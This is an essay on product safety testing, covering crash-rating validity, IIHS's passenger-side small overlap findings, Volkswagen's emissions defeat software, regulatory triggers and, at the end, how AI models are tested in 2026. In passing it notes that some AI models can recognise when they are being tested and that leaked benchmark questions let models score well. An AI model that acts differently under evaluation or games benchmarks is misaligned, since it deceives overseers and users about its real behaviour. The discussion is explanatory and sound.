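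Dividing the cars by head injury score gave a 14% reduction, dividing them by thigh load gave 20%, and dividing them by a composite of all the readings gave 26%. Kahane summarizes the difference as 15 to 25% for cars of equal weight. The top of that range is probably a little too high, because he chose some of the dividing lines, and the weights in the composite, to maximize the difference in these same crashes. Still, every division he tried gave a statistically significant difference in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

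The thigh result is odd because leg injuries seldom kill. Kahane could not fully explain it, but noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading. The test may therefore have partly measured good engineering in general. That kind of prediction can easily fail. A maker that softened only the panel in front of the knees would improve the thigh reading, but might not improve the driver's chance of survival.

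The study leaves out pickups, vans and SUVs, unbelted drivers, and every crash that was not head-on between two cars. Because it compares the two drivers in each crash, a car with a stiff front end could also look safer just by making the crash worse for the other driver, even if it protects its own driver no better than before.

Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones, but cars with poor scores had a higher risk.

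### Twelve Chevrolet Citations

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed NHTSA's crash tests for two senators and had no program of its own to defend. Its auditors first asked how much a score would change if NHTSA crashed the same model again. NHTSA had tried this only once, with 12 Chevrolet Citations built one after another. Three laboratories crashed four each. The average Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was 685, but individual cars scored from 495 to 954.

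From that spread, GAO calculated that the difference between two cars' scores had to be at least 219 to be statistically significant. A car that scored 800 might be no worse than one that scored 600. But the Citation was one model from 1982, and NHTSA later tightened its procedures.

Newer evidence came from carmakers, which had given NHTSA the results of their own nearly identical tests of 1991–94 models. For the driver's seat, 65 of 119 models earned the same star rating in the carmaker's test as in NHTSA's, 45 differed by one star, and 9 differed by two or more. Differences in how the carmakers ran the test may explain some of this disagreement. Tiny differences near a boundary could also change the star rating. With a chest reading of 40 g, a car with a HIC of 550 got five stars and a car with 555 got four.

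Noise in a test's scores limits how well they can predict anything. In standard measurement theory, if repeated tests correlate at *r*, a single test can't correlate with any outcome at more than √*r*. The injury risks from the makers' and NHTSA's tests correlated at 0.72, so the limit is √0.72 ≈ 0.85. That is fairly high, so noise made it hard for a shopper to compare two similar cars but would not have stopped the scores from tracking real danger across the whole market.

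GAO then divided the tested models into fifths by predicted injury risk and compared the groups' death rates in frontal crashes, counting only drivers who were belted or whose air bag had deployed.

| Fifth of tested models | Average predicted injury risk | Death rate (best fifth = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 9% | 100 |
| Second | 14% | 115 |
| Third | 19% | 114 |
| Fourth | 31% | 99 |
| Worst | 72% | 128 |

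Only the worst fifth differed significantly from the others. Its predicted risk was about eight times that of the best fifth, but its death rate was only 28% higher. Some of that gap is expected, because the predicted risk is for one severe crash, while the death rate covers frontal crashes of every severity.

GAO's rates are deaths per registered car, so they have the same weakness as the Volvo and Corvette figures. Differences between drivers could easily hide real differences among the other four groups. But Kahane's paired crashes, which avoid most of that problem, supported the same conclusion. In the early 1990s, a buyer could use the ratings to avoid the worst cars but had little reason to prefer an excellent score to a decent one.

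NHTSA's publicity was less careful. In August 1994 its acting administrator announced that the results were "a valid indication of the crash protection" of various makes and models. The announcement was based on Kahane's report, but Libertiny (1995), in *An Assessment of the Reliability of the NHTSA New Car Assessment Program*, pointed out that the report did not guarantee that any particular model with a better score was safer. He concluded that buyers who relied on the scores would often choose wrongly. Libertiny was right about the announcement, but buyers who often choose wrongly can still be safer on average, and a 15 to 25% lower risk is worth having even with exceptions.

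### The insurers check their own ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published several studies of whether its ratings predict deaths. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) compared drivers in the same crash. When two similar vehicles collided head-on, the driver of the one rated "good" in the offset test had 74% lower odds of dying (95% confidence interval 28% to 91%) than the driver of the one rated "poor". Across all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the estimated reduction was 34%, which could have been due to chance. IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004), written for the public, gave the 74% figure but omitted the confidence interval and the 34% estimate.

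The 74% is not directly comparable with Kahane's much smaller result, because Farmer compared the best of four grades with the worst, while Kahane mostly compared the worst fifth of cars with the rest. The low end of Farmer's interval is also close to Kahane's top estimate. In both studies the middle of the scale was less informative. Death rates per registered vehicle for the two middle grades, "acceptable" and "marginal", did not always fall between those for "good" and "poor".

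European ratings also seem to predict serious harm better than minor harm. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, a review of this research, describes a study by Lie and Tingvall that found that cars with different Euro NCAP grades differed in severe and fatal injuries but not in minor ones. This is reasonable because the test uses a violent crash.

In 2012 IIHS added the *small overlap* test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers included every kind of frontal crash. If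 a quarter of the deaths happened in small overlap crashes and the rating made no difference in the others, the reduction in those crashes would be 0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 48%, though nobody has data good enough to check that figure.

### The side nobody tested

IIHS at first ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car in a crash has a driver and many have no passenger. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. To see how the passenger side performed, IIHS ran the test on that side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

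| SUV | Passenger-side result | Difference from the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small enough to be chance |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Small enough to be chance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between two air bags |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more of the structure pushed into the cabin |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more of the structure pushed into the cabin |
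| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

This is the clearest case in the crash record of designing to the test. When the engineers took off the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side. In their research paper on the same crashes, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) name intrusion as the main reason for the passengers' worse results.

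Seven SUVs of one size can't show how common the problem was across all vehicles. Some of the difference between sides is also to be expected, since the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side. But IIHS also ran the older offset test, with its 40% overlap, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test with the driver on the other side, so a maker selling the same model worldwide has to strengthen both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had routinely tested only the driver's side. In that test, the RAV4 protected the passenger less well than the driver.

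None of this shows that passengers became less safe. Their side may have stayed the same while the driver's side improved, and IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that was quicker. The problem was that buyers could misread the rating. A couple who bought a RAV4 for its good small overlap score would have had no reason to think the score applied only to the driver.

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) describes how Ford had reinforced the driver's side of its 2017 Escape but not the passenger's, and the Escape did badly. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

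The back seat had a similar problem. Frontal ratings concentrated on the people in front, and makers gave them better belts and structures. WYSU (2026) reports that IIHS eventually found a 46% higher risk of death in the back than in the front. Making the front safer would widen that gap even if back seats got no worse. IIHS added a back-seat passenger to its offset test in 2022.

### Software that recognized the test

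Toyota designed the RAV4 to the test by strengthening the driver's side and not the untested passenger side, but the driver's side was as strong on the road as in the laboratory. Volkswagen cheated by making its diesel cars behave differently when they were being tested, so they cleaned their exhaust properly in the laboratory and much less well on the road.

Regulators measured emissions with the car's wheels on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, at full strength during a test and reduced those controls in ordinary driving.

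In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group whose study exposed this cheat, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. The engineers connected portable analyzers inside the cars to the exhaust pipes. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides when tested on rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

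Hills, traffic and cold engines all raise emissions, so a moderate excess on the road would have proved little. Emissions 15 times the limit were hard to explain that way, especially as the third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed near or below the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulators tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. In September 2015, while regulators were withholding approval of its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had software that turned emissions controls fully on only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

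The European Union had been developing a road test since 2011, because diesels there were polluting much more in traffic than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways, with an exhaust analyzer attached. At first the road limit for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometer instead of 80. The EU later cut the multiple to 1.43. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers within days of the announcement that it would add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, but it didn't say which conditions.

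Some software can recognize when it is being tested, as can some AI models, and an unpredictable test makes this harder. But such a test is also harder to repeat, because wind, traffic and temperature can differ between two drives on the same road. The court in the *Chrysler* case would probably have rejected a crash standard that varied in this way. Testers can use both methods, running a repeatable test in the laboratory and then checking on the road whether the result holds in ordinary driving.

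### "Scores rose, so safety rose"

The argument that better scores must have meant safer cars, thanks to the tests, depends on four premises:

1. The cars really changed, and the higher scores were not luck.
2. The changes protect people in real crashes like the test.
3. The changes don't do as much harm in other crashes.
4. The testing program caused the changes.

The cars almost certainly changed. Kahane found that the average HIC in NHTSA's test fell from 1,052 for 1979–82 models to 827 for 1987–91 models. One crash per model is a noisy measurement, but averaging over dozens of models cancels out most of the noise. *Frontal NCAP performance and field injury over 40 years* (Viano, 2024) compared 31 tests of small and midsize cars. The crash pushed the wall between the engine and the cabin back by an average of 235 millimeters in cars from around 1980 and 17 millimeters in cars from around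 2020.

The evidence on crashes like the test is also good. After adjusting for weight, age and sex, Kahane found that a belted driver's risk of death in a head-on collision was about 24% lower in 1987–91 models than in 1979–82 models. NHTSA's test changes a car's speed by about 39 mph, slightly more than the impact speed because the car rebounds. In Viano's figures for real frontal crashes with a speed change of 35 to 40 mph, about 14% of belted drivers suffered severe or fatal injuries in 1988–91, compared with about 7% of belted occupants in 1994–2015.

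The main dispute is whether the improvement carries over to other crashes. Viano, who once worked on car safety at General Motors and supported NHTSA's test, now thinks it has little relevance to real crashes. He calculates that only 0.33% of belted people in frontal crashes, and 8.6% of those severely injured or killed, are in crashes as severe as the test. Almost half of the severe injuries happen when the car's speed changes by less than 25 mph. He argues that makers have tuned belts and air bags to a single violent crash, and he shares the old worry about stiff cars in milder ones. Drivers' HIC scores fell 76% between 1980 and 2020 cars. But the risk of serious injury to a belted driver in a real frontal crash was 1.66% in models before 1990 and 1.39% in models since 2010, a difference within the margin of error.

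The 0.33% figure is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. If those crashes produce 8.6% of the severe injuries, they are about 26 times as dangerous as the average frontal crash, and a safety test should concentrate on dangerous crashes. A successful test also reduces the share of harm that comes from the kind of crash it covers. In an IIHS study described in Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*, only 6% of belted people seriously injured in frontal crashes had been in full-width impacts like NHTSA's test. The article attributes this partly to the test, because cars had become so good at protecting people in that kind of crash.

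Viano's finding of no meaningful change in injuries is also weaker than it looks. The two risks have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points, so the difference between them is

0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.37² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.27 ± 0.97.

The true change could be anything from a fall of 1.2 points, which would be most of the original risk, to a rise of 0.7. To show how added injuries in slow crashes could cancel out the gains in fast ones, Viano calculated that the newer cars had about 9,100 fewer severe injuries in fast crashes and about 9,000 more in slow ones. But he had no earlier data for crashes below 20 mph and assumed that the risk had risen as it had at slightly higher speeds, so his warning about slow crashes is plausible but unproven. The head-on collisions Kahane studied happened at many speeds and angles, which is some evidence that protection extends beyond the exact test conditions,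 but all of them were severe enough to kill someone.

The least certain premise is that the tests caused the improvement. Fewer than a quarter of 1979 models met the federal standard's injury limits at 35 mph, while more than 60% of 1986–91 models did. Kahane warned that his study could not show why, because the rule requiring air bags or automatic belts was changing cars at the same time. GAO thought the tests contributed to the improvement but couldn't say how much.

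IIHS has since put a number on its own share. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test they asked how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had never risen. With *F* deaths in a year, a good rating that cuts the death rate by a fraction *E*, and a share of good vehicles that has risen from *G*₀ to *G*, the lives saved that year are

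*F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) ÷ (1 − *E* × *G*).

Suppose 1,000 people died after the share of good vehicles had risen from 10% to 90%, and a good rating cut the death rate by 20%. The tests would have saved 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 195 lives. If half of that 20% were due to safer people driving the better cars, the estimate would drop to about 88.

That is a serious worry, because Schumacher and colleagues measured *E* with deaths per registered vehicle and did not adjust for drivers' age or sex. They did separate belted from unbelted people, and they note that most of their values are close to those from earlier studies with fuller adjustments. Their larger assumption is that without IIHS the share of good vehicles would not have changed for up to 25 years. NHTSA's ratings, new federal rules and lawsuits would surely have changed it somewhat. In the other direction, the estimate leaves out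 improvements to vehicles that IIHS never rated.

The paper values the lives saved at $538 billion and compares this with the $600 million that insurers gave IIHS and its sister institute, a return of nearly 900 to 1. That ratio includes the cost of the crash tests but not what carmakers and buyers paid for stronger cars.

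## What set off each broadening

IIHS's estimate of the lives its ratings saved depends on what carmakers would have done without the ratings. Similarly, an event or change counts as a *trigger* if, without it, the tests would probably not have broadened when they did. Harm is seldom the trigger, because people had usually been getting hurt for years before anyone changed a test.

### Eleven broadenings

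Each delay in the table starts from an early, clear record that somebody understood the problem, such as a patent or an official document, so the real delay may be longer.

| Broadening | How long people had known of the problem | Immediate event | Who pressed for change | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National elevator code, 1921 | 62 years (interlock patent, 1859) | No single event on record | Engineers, insurers, officials | No clear record |
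| Rules for elevators without operators, 1955 | New problem | Passengers took over from operators | The code committee | No clear record |
| Federal crash standards for cars, 1966 | 24 years (De Haven's study, 1942) | The public learned that GM had investigated Nader | Nader, senators, President Johnson, trial lawyers | Carmakers |
| Published crash ratings, 1979 | 7 years (law of 1972) | NHTSA could not raise the speed of its compulsory test | Claybrook and her engineers | Carmakers |
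| Older adults in packaging tests, 1995 | 5 years (CPSC's proposal, 1990) | No single event on record | CPSC | No clear record |
| Law ordering new tire rules, 2000 | Over 30 years without an update | Firestone's tire recall | Congress, safety groups | Almost nobody |
| Home elevator gap back to 4 inches, 2016 | 85 years (Otis's guard patent, 1931) | A petition that listed child deaths | Safety groups, a law firm | Most of the home elevator committee, at first |
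| Passenger-side crash rating, 2017 | 1 year (IIHS's own tests, 2016) | IIHS crashed seven SUVs on the untested side | IIHS | No clear record |
| Road test for car exhaust in Europe, 2017 | 6 years (work on the test began in 2011) | Volkswagen admitted cheating | EU officials | No clear record |
| Text and video for deaf elevator passengers, 2018 | 27 years (federal guidance, 1991) | A campaigner's proposal | People with hearing or speech loss | Apartment owners |
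| Dresser test with loaded drawers, 2023 | 23 years (first dresser standard, 2000) | Congress passed STURDY | CPSC staff, Congress | No clear record |

Only three of the 11 events that directly set off a broadening were disasters or scandals: the GM affair, the Firestone recall and Volkswagen's admission. IIHS could act within a year because it owned the test and needed nobody's consent. Closing the gap in home elevators, by contrast, depended on a committee that had already voted to leave it alone.

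The last column is the weakest because supporters of a rule tend to publish their reasons, while opponents often make their case in meetings that nobody writes up. "No clear record" therefore doesn't mean that nobody objected.

### Eight possible triggers

Explanations of these changes draw on eight kinds of trigger:

- *Growth in exposure*: more people use the product, or use it more often, so total harm rises even if each use is as safe as before.
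- *A count of harm by cause*: somebody sorts deaths or injuries by how they happened, which shows what a test is missing.
- *A new causal account*: a new explanation traces harm to a feature of the product that a test can measure, as the idea of the second collision did for car interiors.
- *A disaster or scandal*: a sudden event brings severe harm, or a company's misconduct, to the attention of the public and officials at about the same time.
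- *Liability and insurance costs*: whoever pays for accidents finds it cheaper to prevent some of them.
- *Organized users*: people who use the product or get hurt by it, or their relatives, make a specific request as a group.
- *A change in the product*: new technology creates a hazard that the old test misses, or makes a remedy affordable.
- *Discovery of gaming*: somebody shows that products score well because of the test conditions and do worse outside them.

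A broadening can need more than one trigger. As early as 1991, federal accessibility guidance, reproduced by Corada, recommended that emergency systems in elevators "ideally" have both voice and visual display. Groups representing deaf people were organized when the U.S. Access Board turned down their request, partly because there was no suitable device. By 2015 video links were cheap and a similar request succeeded, so the change probably required both organization and technology.

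The proposal passed despite some opposition. In *Industry Provides Building Code Recommendations to ICC*, NMHC, an apartment industry group, urged a vote against it because "There is no standard for installation of the system". That was a fair technical complaint, and NEII, the elevator industry's trade association, made a similar one after the rule passed. NEII supported the rule's intent but told Hawaii officials that the rule conflicted with earlier editions of the elevator code (NEII, 2021).

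Published crash ratings don't fit any of the eight well. People wrote to NHTSA for safety information, but they were not a group with a proposal. Testing sometimes broadens in one direction because someone has blocked another. Here, NHTSA published results from crash tests at 35 mph partly because it couldn't raise the speed of the compulsory test.

### The argument from disaster

Scholars of regulation often say that new laws follow tragedies or scandals. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this a "commonplace assertion" and include Nader's book among the usual examples. Applied to testing, the argument runs:

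1. A product causes a serious harm that the existing tests miss.
2. A sudden event makes the public and officials notice it.
3. Officials then act, though they would not have acted otherwise.
4. They act by broadening a test, and not only by punishing a company or recalling a product.

The evidence supports the conclusion only if it means that disasters sometimes cause testing, not that they reliably do or that testing never broadens without one.

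A poisoning in 1937 is probably the best example. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to demand proof of safety before a company sold a new drug. Congress gave it that power the next year.

But reformers had been working on the law long before the poisonings. Carpenter and Sin's sources include Senate hearings on food and drug bills held in December 1933, almost four years earlier. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the law, describes a five-year struggle among interest groups. A new law might have passed without the deaths, though perhaps later.

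The deaths may have mattered more for what the law contained. *Part II* of the FDA's official history lists changes the agency was seeking by the early 1930s, such as factory inspections, control of advertising and a ban on false claims for drugs, but it doesn't list safety tests before sale. This suggests that the disaster added the testing requirement, though it is weak evidence because the list is incomplete.

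The role of the GM scandal of 1966 is harder to judge because much else was going on. Road death rates had risen in the early 1960s. The Cato Institute's *Oversteer*, which is skeptical of federal car rules, adds that insurance costs had risen sharply and that trial lawyers had published a report called "Murder by Motor". *Automobile Safety*, an encyclopedia article, says researchers had shown carmakers the crash evidence in 1955 and 1956 and got little response. It also mentions widespread anger about defective cars.

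President Johnson also wanted reform. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that Johnson told about 200 people at the signing that traffic had killed nearly three times as many Americans that century as all the country's wars. The scandal may have silenced opponents who would have weakened the bill, but it can't have mattered only by swinging the last few votes, since Congress passed the Act unanimously. It also helped pay for later campaigns, since Nader launched his movement with $284,000 from a settlement with GM.

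The timing of the Firestone case fits the argument very well, but the case also shows how little can result. In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tires after tread failures had killed people, many of them in Ford SUVs. Congress soon passed the TREAD Act without opposition. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) explain in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the federal standard for car tires was more than 30 years old and predated the radial tires that nearly every car now used. NHTSA considered the standard too obsolete to enforce.

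The old rule was so bad that it needed replacing, and even the tire industry supported an update. Yet Mashaw and Harfst consider the law timid. One provision moved the identification number from the inner side of the tire to the outer, where owners could read it. Another required a low-tire-pressure warning, which NHTSA had been investigating since the 1970s and Toyota already offered on some models.

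It is also easy to find a disaster before almost any rule. Suppose a product has a 20% chance each year of a widely reported accident, and that these accidents have no effect on its rules. The chance of at least one in the ten years before a new rule is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

If only the last year counts, the chance is 20%. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, notes that new rules after a crisis often take a decade or more. That may well be true, since investigating causes and writing rules takes time. But anyone who allows for such a long delay needs evidence beyond the order of events, such as votes that changed or a bill that was rewritten.

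### Broadening without a disaster

Chicago's health department recorded roughly 365 elevator deaths from 1881 to 1905, but the first national code didn't come until 1921. Its drafters seem to have responded to growing elevator use, insurers' costs and inconsistent local rules. There is no record of a single accident that prompted them.

Engineers were already drafting when the Bureau of Standards joined them, so the Bureau's count of deaths by cause did not start the work either. The count came in time to inform the argument over landing doors, so evidence can shape a broadening without setting it off.

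Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Most elevator deaths don't fit this definition, because they were ordinary accidents that killed one person at a time. Car crashes were even more ordinary. They killed forty thousand people a year, or about 110 a day, so newspapers couldn't treat each day's deaths as a turning point.

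Regulation can change without a disaster. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from outside product testing. Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which limited pollution from power plants, in 1990 without a crisis beforehand. A disaster may also not be enough to change regulation, since the same chapter suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change.

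The home elevator gap is a worse case for the argument, because the code committee widened the permitted gap in 1981, although inventors had understood the danger to children for 50 years. A death at a Maine inn in 2001 led Otis to fit guards for free, but the committee still did not restore the old limit. The code changed only after safety groups petitioned a federal agency.

### Two cities

Two hypothetical cities in 1910 each have 60 elevator deaths a year. The coroner in one writes "killed by elevator" on every certificate, while the coroner in the other also records how each person died. The mix of causes is the same as in Cook County, so about 48 people die at the landing, by falling or being crushed, and about four die in falling cars.

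Then a rope breaks in each city, and four people die in a crowded department store. The council that doesn't know what causes its elevator deaths will probably respond to the dramatic accident by ordering better rope safeties, which can save at most about four people in an ordinary year. The other council knows that most deaths happen at the doors. If it orders door interlocks and they prevent half of those deaths, they save 24 people a year.

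The accident gave both councils the same motive to broaden testing, but their records determined which test each was likely to broaden. Without the accident, the second city might have done nothing with its excellent records for years.

A city with poor records could use its neighbor's, much as the code's drafters relied on figures from Chicago and Manhattan. But somebody had to collect those records first, and they had to understand what was causing the injuries to choose useful categories. If police recorded only which driver was at fault, the records would never show that the steering column killed him. A 1968 traffic-safety report quoted by The Harvard Crimson complained that accidents, records and regulators had all multiplied for decades, and that the one thing that didn't accumulate was "reliable research evidence as to what was going on".

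### What decides the response

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Its main finding is that attention depends on how visible the damage is, how much the press covers it and whether advocacy groups take it up. Birkland and Schwaeble's *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. The home elevator cases fit these findings quite well. The children's deaths were scattered over decades and many towns, so somebody had to find the parents before they could act together.

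Balleisen focuses more on what governments do once they are paying attention. He says several factors separate significant change from cosmetic change, including the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, repeated crises and, most usefully here, how much officials had already invested in reforms that had stalled. He lists the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

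In several of these cases, reforms had stalled before the event, including the drug bills, Europe's road test and the tire pressure warnings. Each event probably brought forward something people had already prepared. Without that preparation, officials in a hurry have to choose from whatever is available. *Policy Shock*, a book on crises by Balleisen, his colleagues and others, describes responses that range from stricter standards to cosmetic changes that disguise inaction.

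Mashaw and Harfst give more weight to the courts. From 1968 to 1978 NHTSA lost six of the ten cases that challenged its rules, including the *Chrysler* case over the crash dummy. Judges wanted evidence that new equipment worked on the road, but companies had no reason to install it until a rule required it. NHTSA won several recall cases over the same period. It therefore wrote fewer standards and had more cars recalled. From 1976 to 1980 it oversaw recalls of more than 39 million vehicles.

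This matters for the last premise of the disaster argument because a recall repairs a known defect without adding to the test for the next car. Recalls also can't address much of the danger, since vehicle failure accounted for 130 of the 5,471 crashes in a federal survey, or 2.4%. But Mashaw and Harfst cite an economic model in which a recall cut a car model's accidents by about 10%, so recalls may do more good than the survey suggests.

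Politics also mattered, because one committee chairman could hold up the response to road deaths. Representative John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee responsible for car safety from 1981 to 1995 and stopped almost every important bill on the subject, while more than 40,000 people died on the roads in most of those years. The Center for Auto Safety, an opponent of Dingell, estimated in 1989 that the measures he had opposed could have saved 100,000 lives, a figure that assumes all of them would have worked.

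The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes this account of a stalled agency. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data don't support claims of a slowdown in rulemaking and a surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules reveals little about what the rules accomplish. For example, when Congress ordered NHTSA in 1991 to require air bags, carmakers already planned to put them in 90% of passenger vehicles by the 1995 models. Both sides could be right if NHTSA kept issuing rules that demanded less.

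Lee Vinsel's history *Moving Violations* (2019) traces car regulation back to speed limits for the first cars and argues that regulation often encouraged new technology by bringing experts together to work on a problem. That fits the Cornell researchers, the dummy engineers and the elevator code's committees better than an explanation based on sudden shocks. Mashaw and Harfst are more pessimistic because they think the courts rejected the most ambitious part of the 1966 Act. They and Vinsel disagree partly about what to measure. Cars did get much safer, but nobody knows how much safer they would have become if NHTSA had won more of its early cases.

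People also disagree about whether organized groups of users should be able to prompt new safety rules. Between 1998 and 2012 Congress passed five narrow laws on car safety, mostly to protect groups such as children, short women and people with impaired sight. One led to minimum sound requirements for hybrid and electric cars, whose quiet motors had created a new hazard for blind pedestrians. Mashaw and Harfst object that such laws often made NHTSA spend its time on "infinitesimal populations". They have a point, since how well a group organizes is a poor guide to how many people are dying. But without such laws a child behind a reversing car has no way to influence its design, and NHTSA had neglected some larger problems for decades before they were passed.

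### Reversals and missing cases

Users can also narrow a regime. The *Chrysler* ruling left carmakers free to meet part of the federal rule with a device that kept the car from starting until people buckled up, and carmakers put it in 1974 models. Supporters had estimated that the device could save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it. Congress banned the requirement in 1974, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

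That estimate may have been optimistic, because many drivers would have bypassed the device. But it wasn't absurd, since belts saved many more lives once states began requiring people to wear them in the 1980s. Drivers accepted those laws more readily than cars that wouldn't start until belts were fastened.

In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew the rule requiring air bags or automatic belts before it took effect. Insurers, who paid for crash injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that NHTSA had not properly explained the withdrawal. Liability and insurance costs can therefore help preserve a broad test as well as create one.

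Guns are the most striking American product left out of this history. Congress excluded them from the goods CPSC may regulate, so the agency can't require a test of whether a pistol fires when dropped. Mass shootings have drawn enormous attention to guns, but the exclusion remains. A drop test wouldn't prevent those shootings, because the weapons work as their makers intended. It would address accidental deaths, which mostly happen one at a time and get much less attention.

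The 11 cases in the table can't show how often any trigger leads to broader testing. They are few and mostly American, and each was included because testing broadened. If only five of 100 scandals led to a new test, a history of those five tests would still show a scandal behind each one. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, which mostly covers crises that were followed by some change in regulation. A fair estimate would need a list of disasters, organized campaigns and death counts chosen without regard to what happened next.

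## How AI systems are tested in 2026, and by whom

The company that builds an AI model still controls much of how outsiders test it. In 2026 outsiders gained a larger part in testing *frontier* models, the most capable ones, but often through agreements that a company could refuse or procedures that the public could not read. Four kinds of test now exist.

| Kind of test | Who sets the terms? | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad result? |
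|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whoever wrote the tasks, though developers choose which scores to advertise | Usually everyone | A lower ranking |
| Developer's evaluation before release | The developer | The developer, with a summary for the public | Whatever the developer decides |
| Government institute's test | The institute, if the developer grants access | Officials and the developer, sometimes the public | Advice or political pressure |
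| Outside audit | Usually a contract between developer and auditor | The developer, and others if the contract allows | Depends on the contract or on state law |

### Benchmarks and developers' own tests

A benchmark works like a school exam. Its authors collect tasks, a program gives them to the model, and another program, or sometimes a second AI model, marks the output. A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%, with a margin of error of

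1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points either way. A rival that scores 82% may therefore be no better. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and whether it can use tools such as a web browser.

That margin accounts only for luck in the choice of questions. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argued in 2025 that public rankings encourage developers to train for the test, and that a model can learn the answers if the questions leak into its training data. They run organizations that carry out a different kind of evaluation, so they have something to gain from the argument, and newer models have replaced the ones they criticized. But leaked questions are a problem for newer models too. They can also mislead buyers more than Toyota's RAV4 did, because the RAV4 was at least strong on one side, the driver's, while a memorized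 answer doesn't help with a different question.

Before releasing a model, developers also check it for dangerous abilities. For example, testers may give it access to a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. An *uplift study* compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, to measure how much the model adds to their ability to do something harmful. NIST, the federal measurement laboratory formerly called the Bureau of Standards, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for such studies.

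The developer usually decides which results call for stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards are good enough. By the definitions in the first section, this is a manufacturer's specification. It can still lead a developer to delay a release, even though a delay costs it sales. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release to build better protection against unauthorized hacking, and that its chief executive was prepared to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. But Anthropic also decides when the model is safe enough, and a competitor with the same test results could release its model at once.

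### Government tests

The American testing center belongs to NIST and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a small office with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center still issues guidance, and NIST has posted an item about GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

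More funding doesn't guarantee testers access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the maker, but an institute that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

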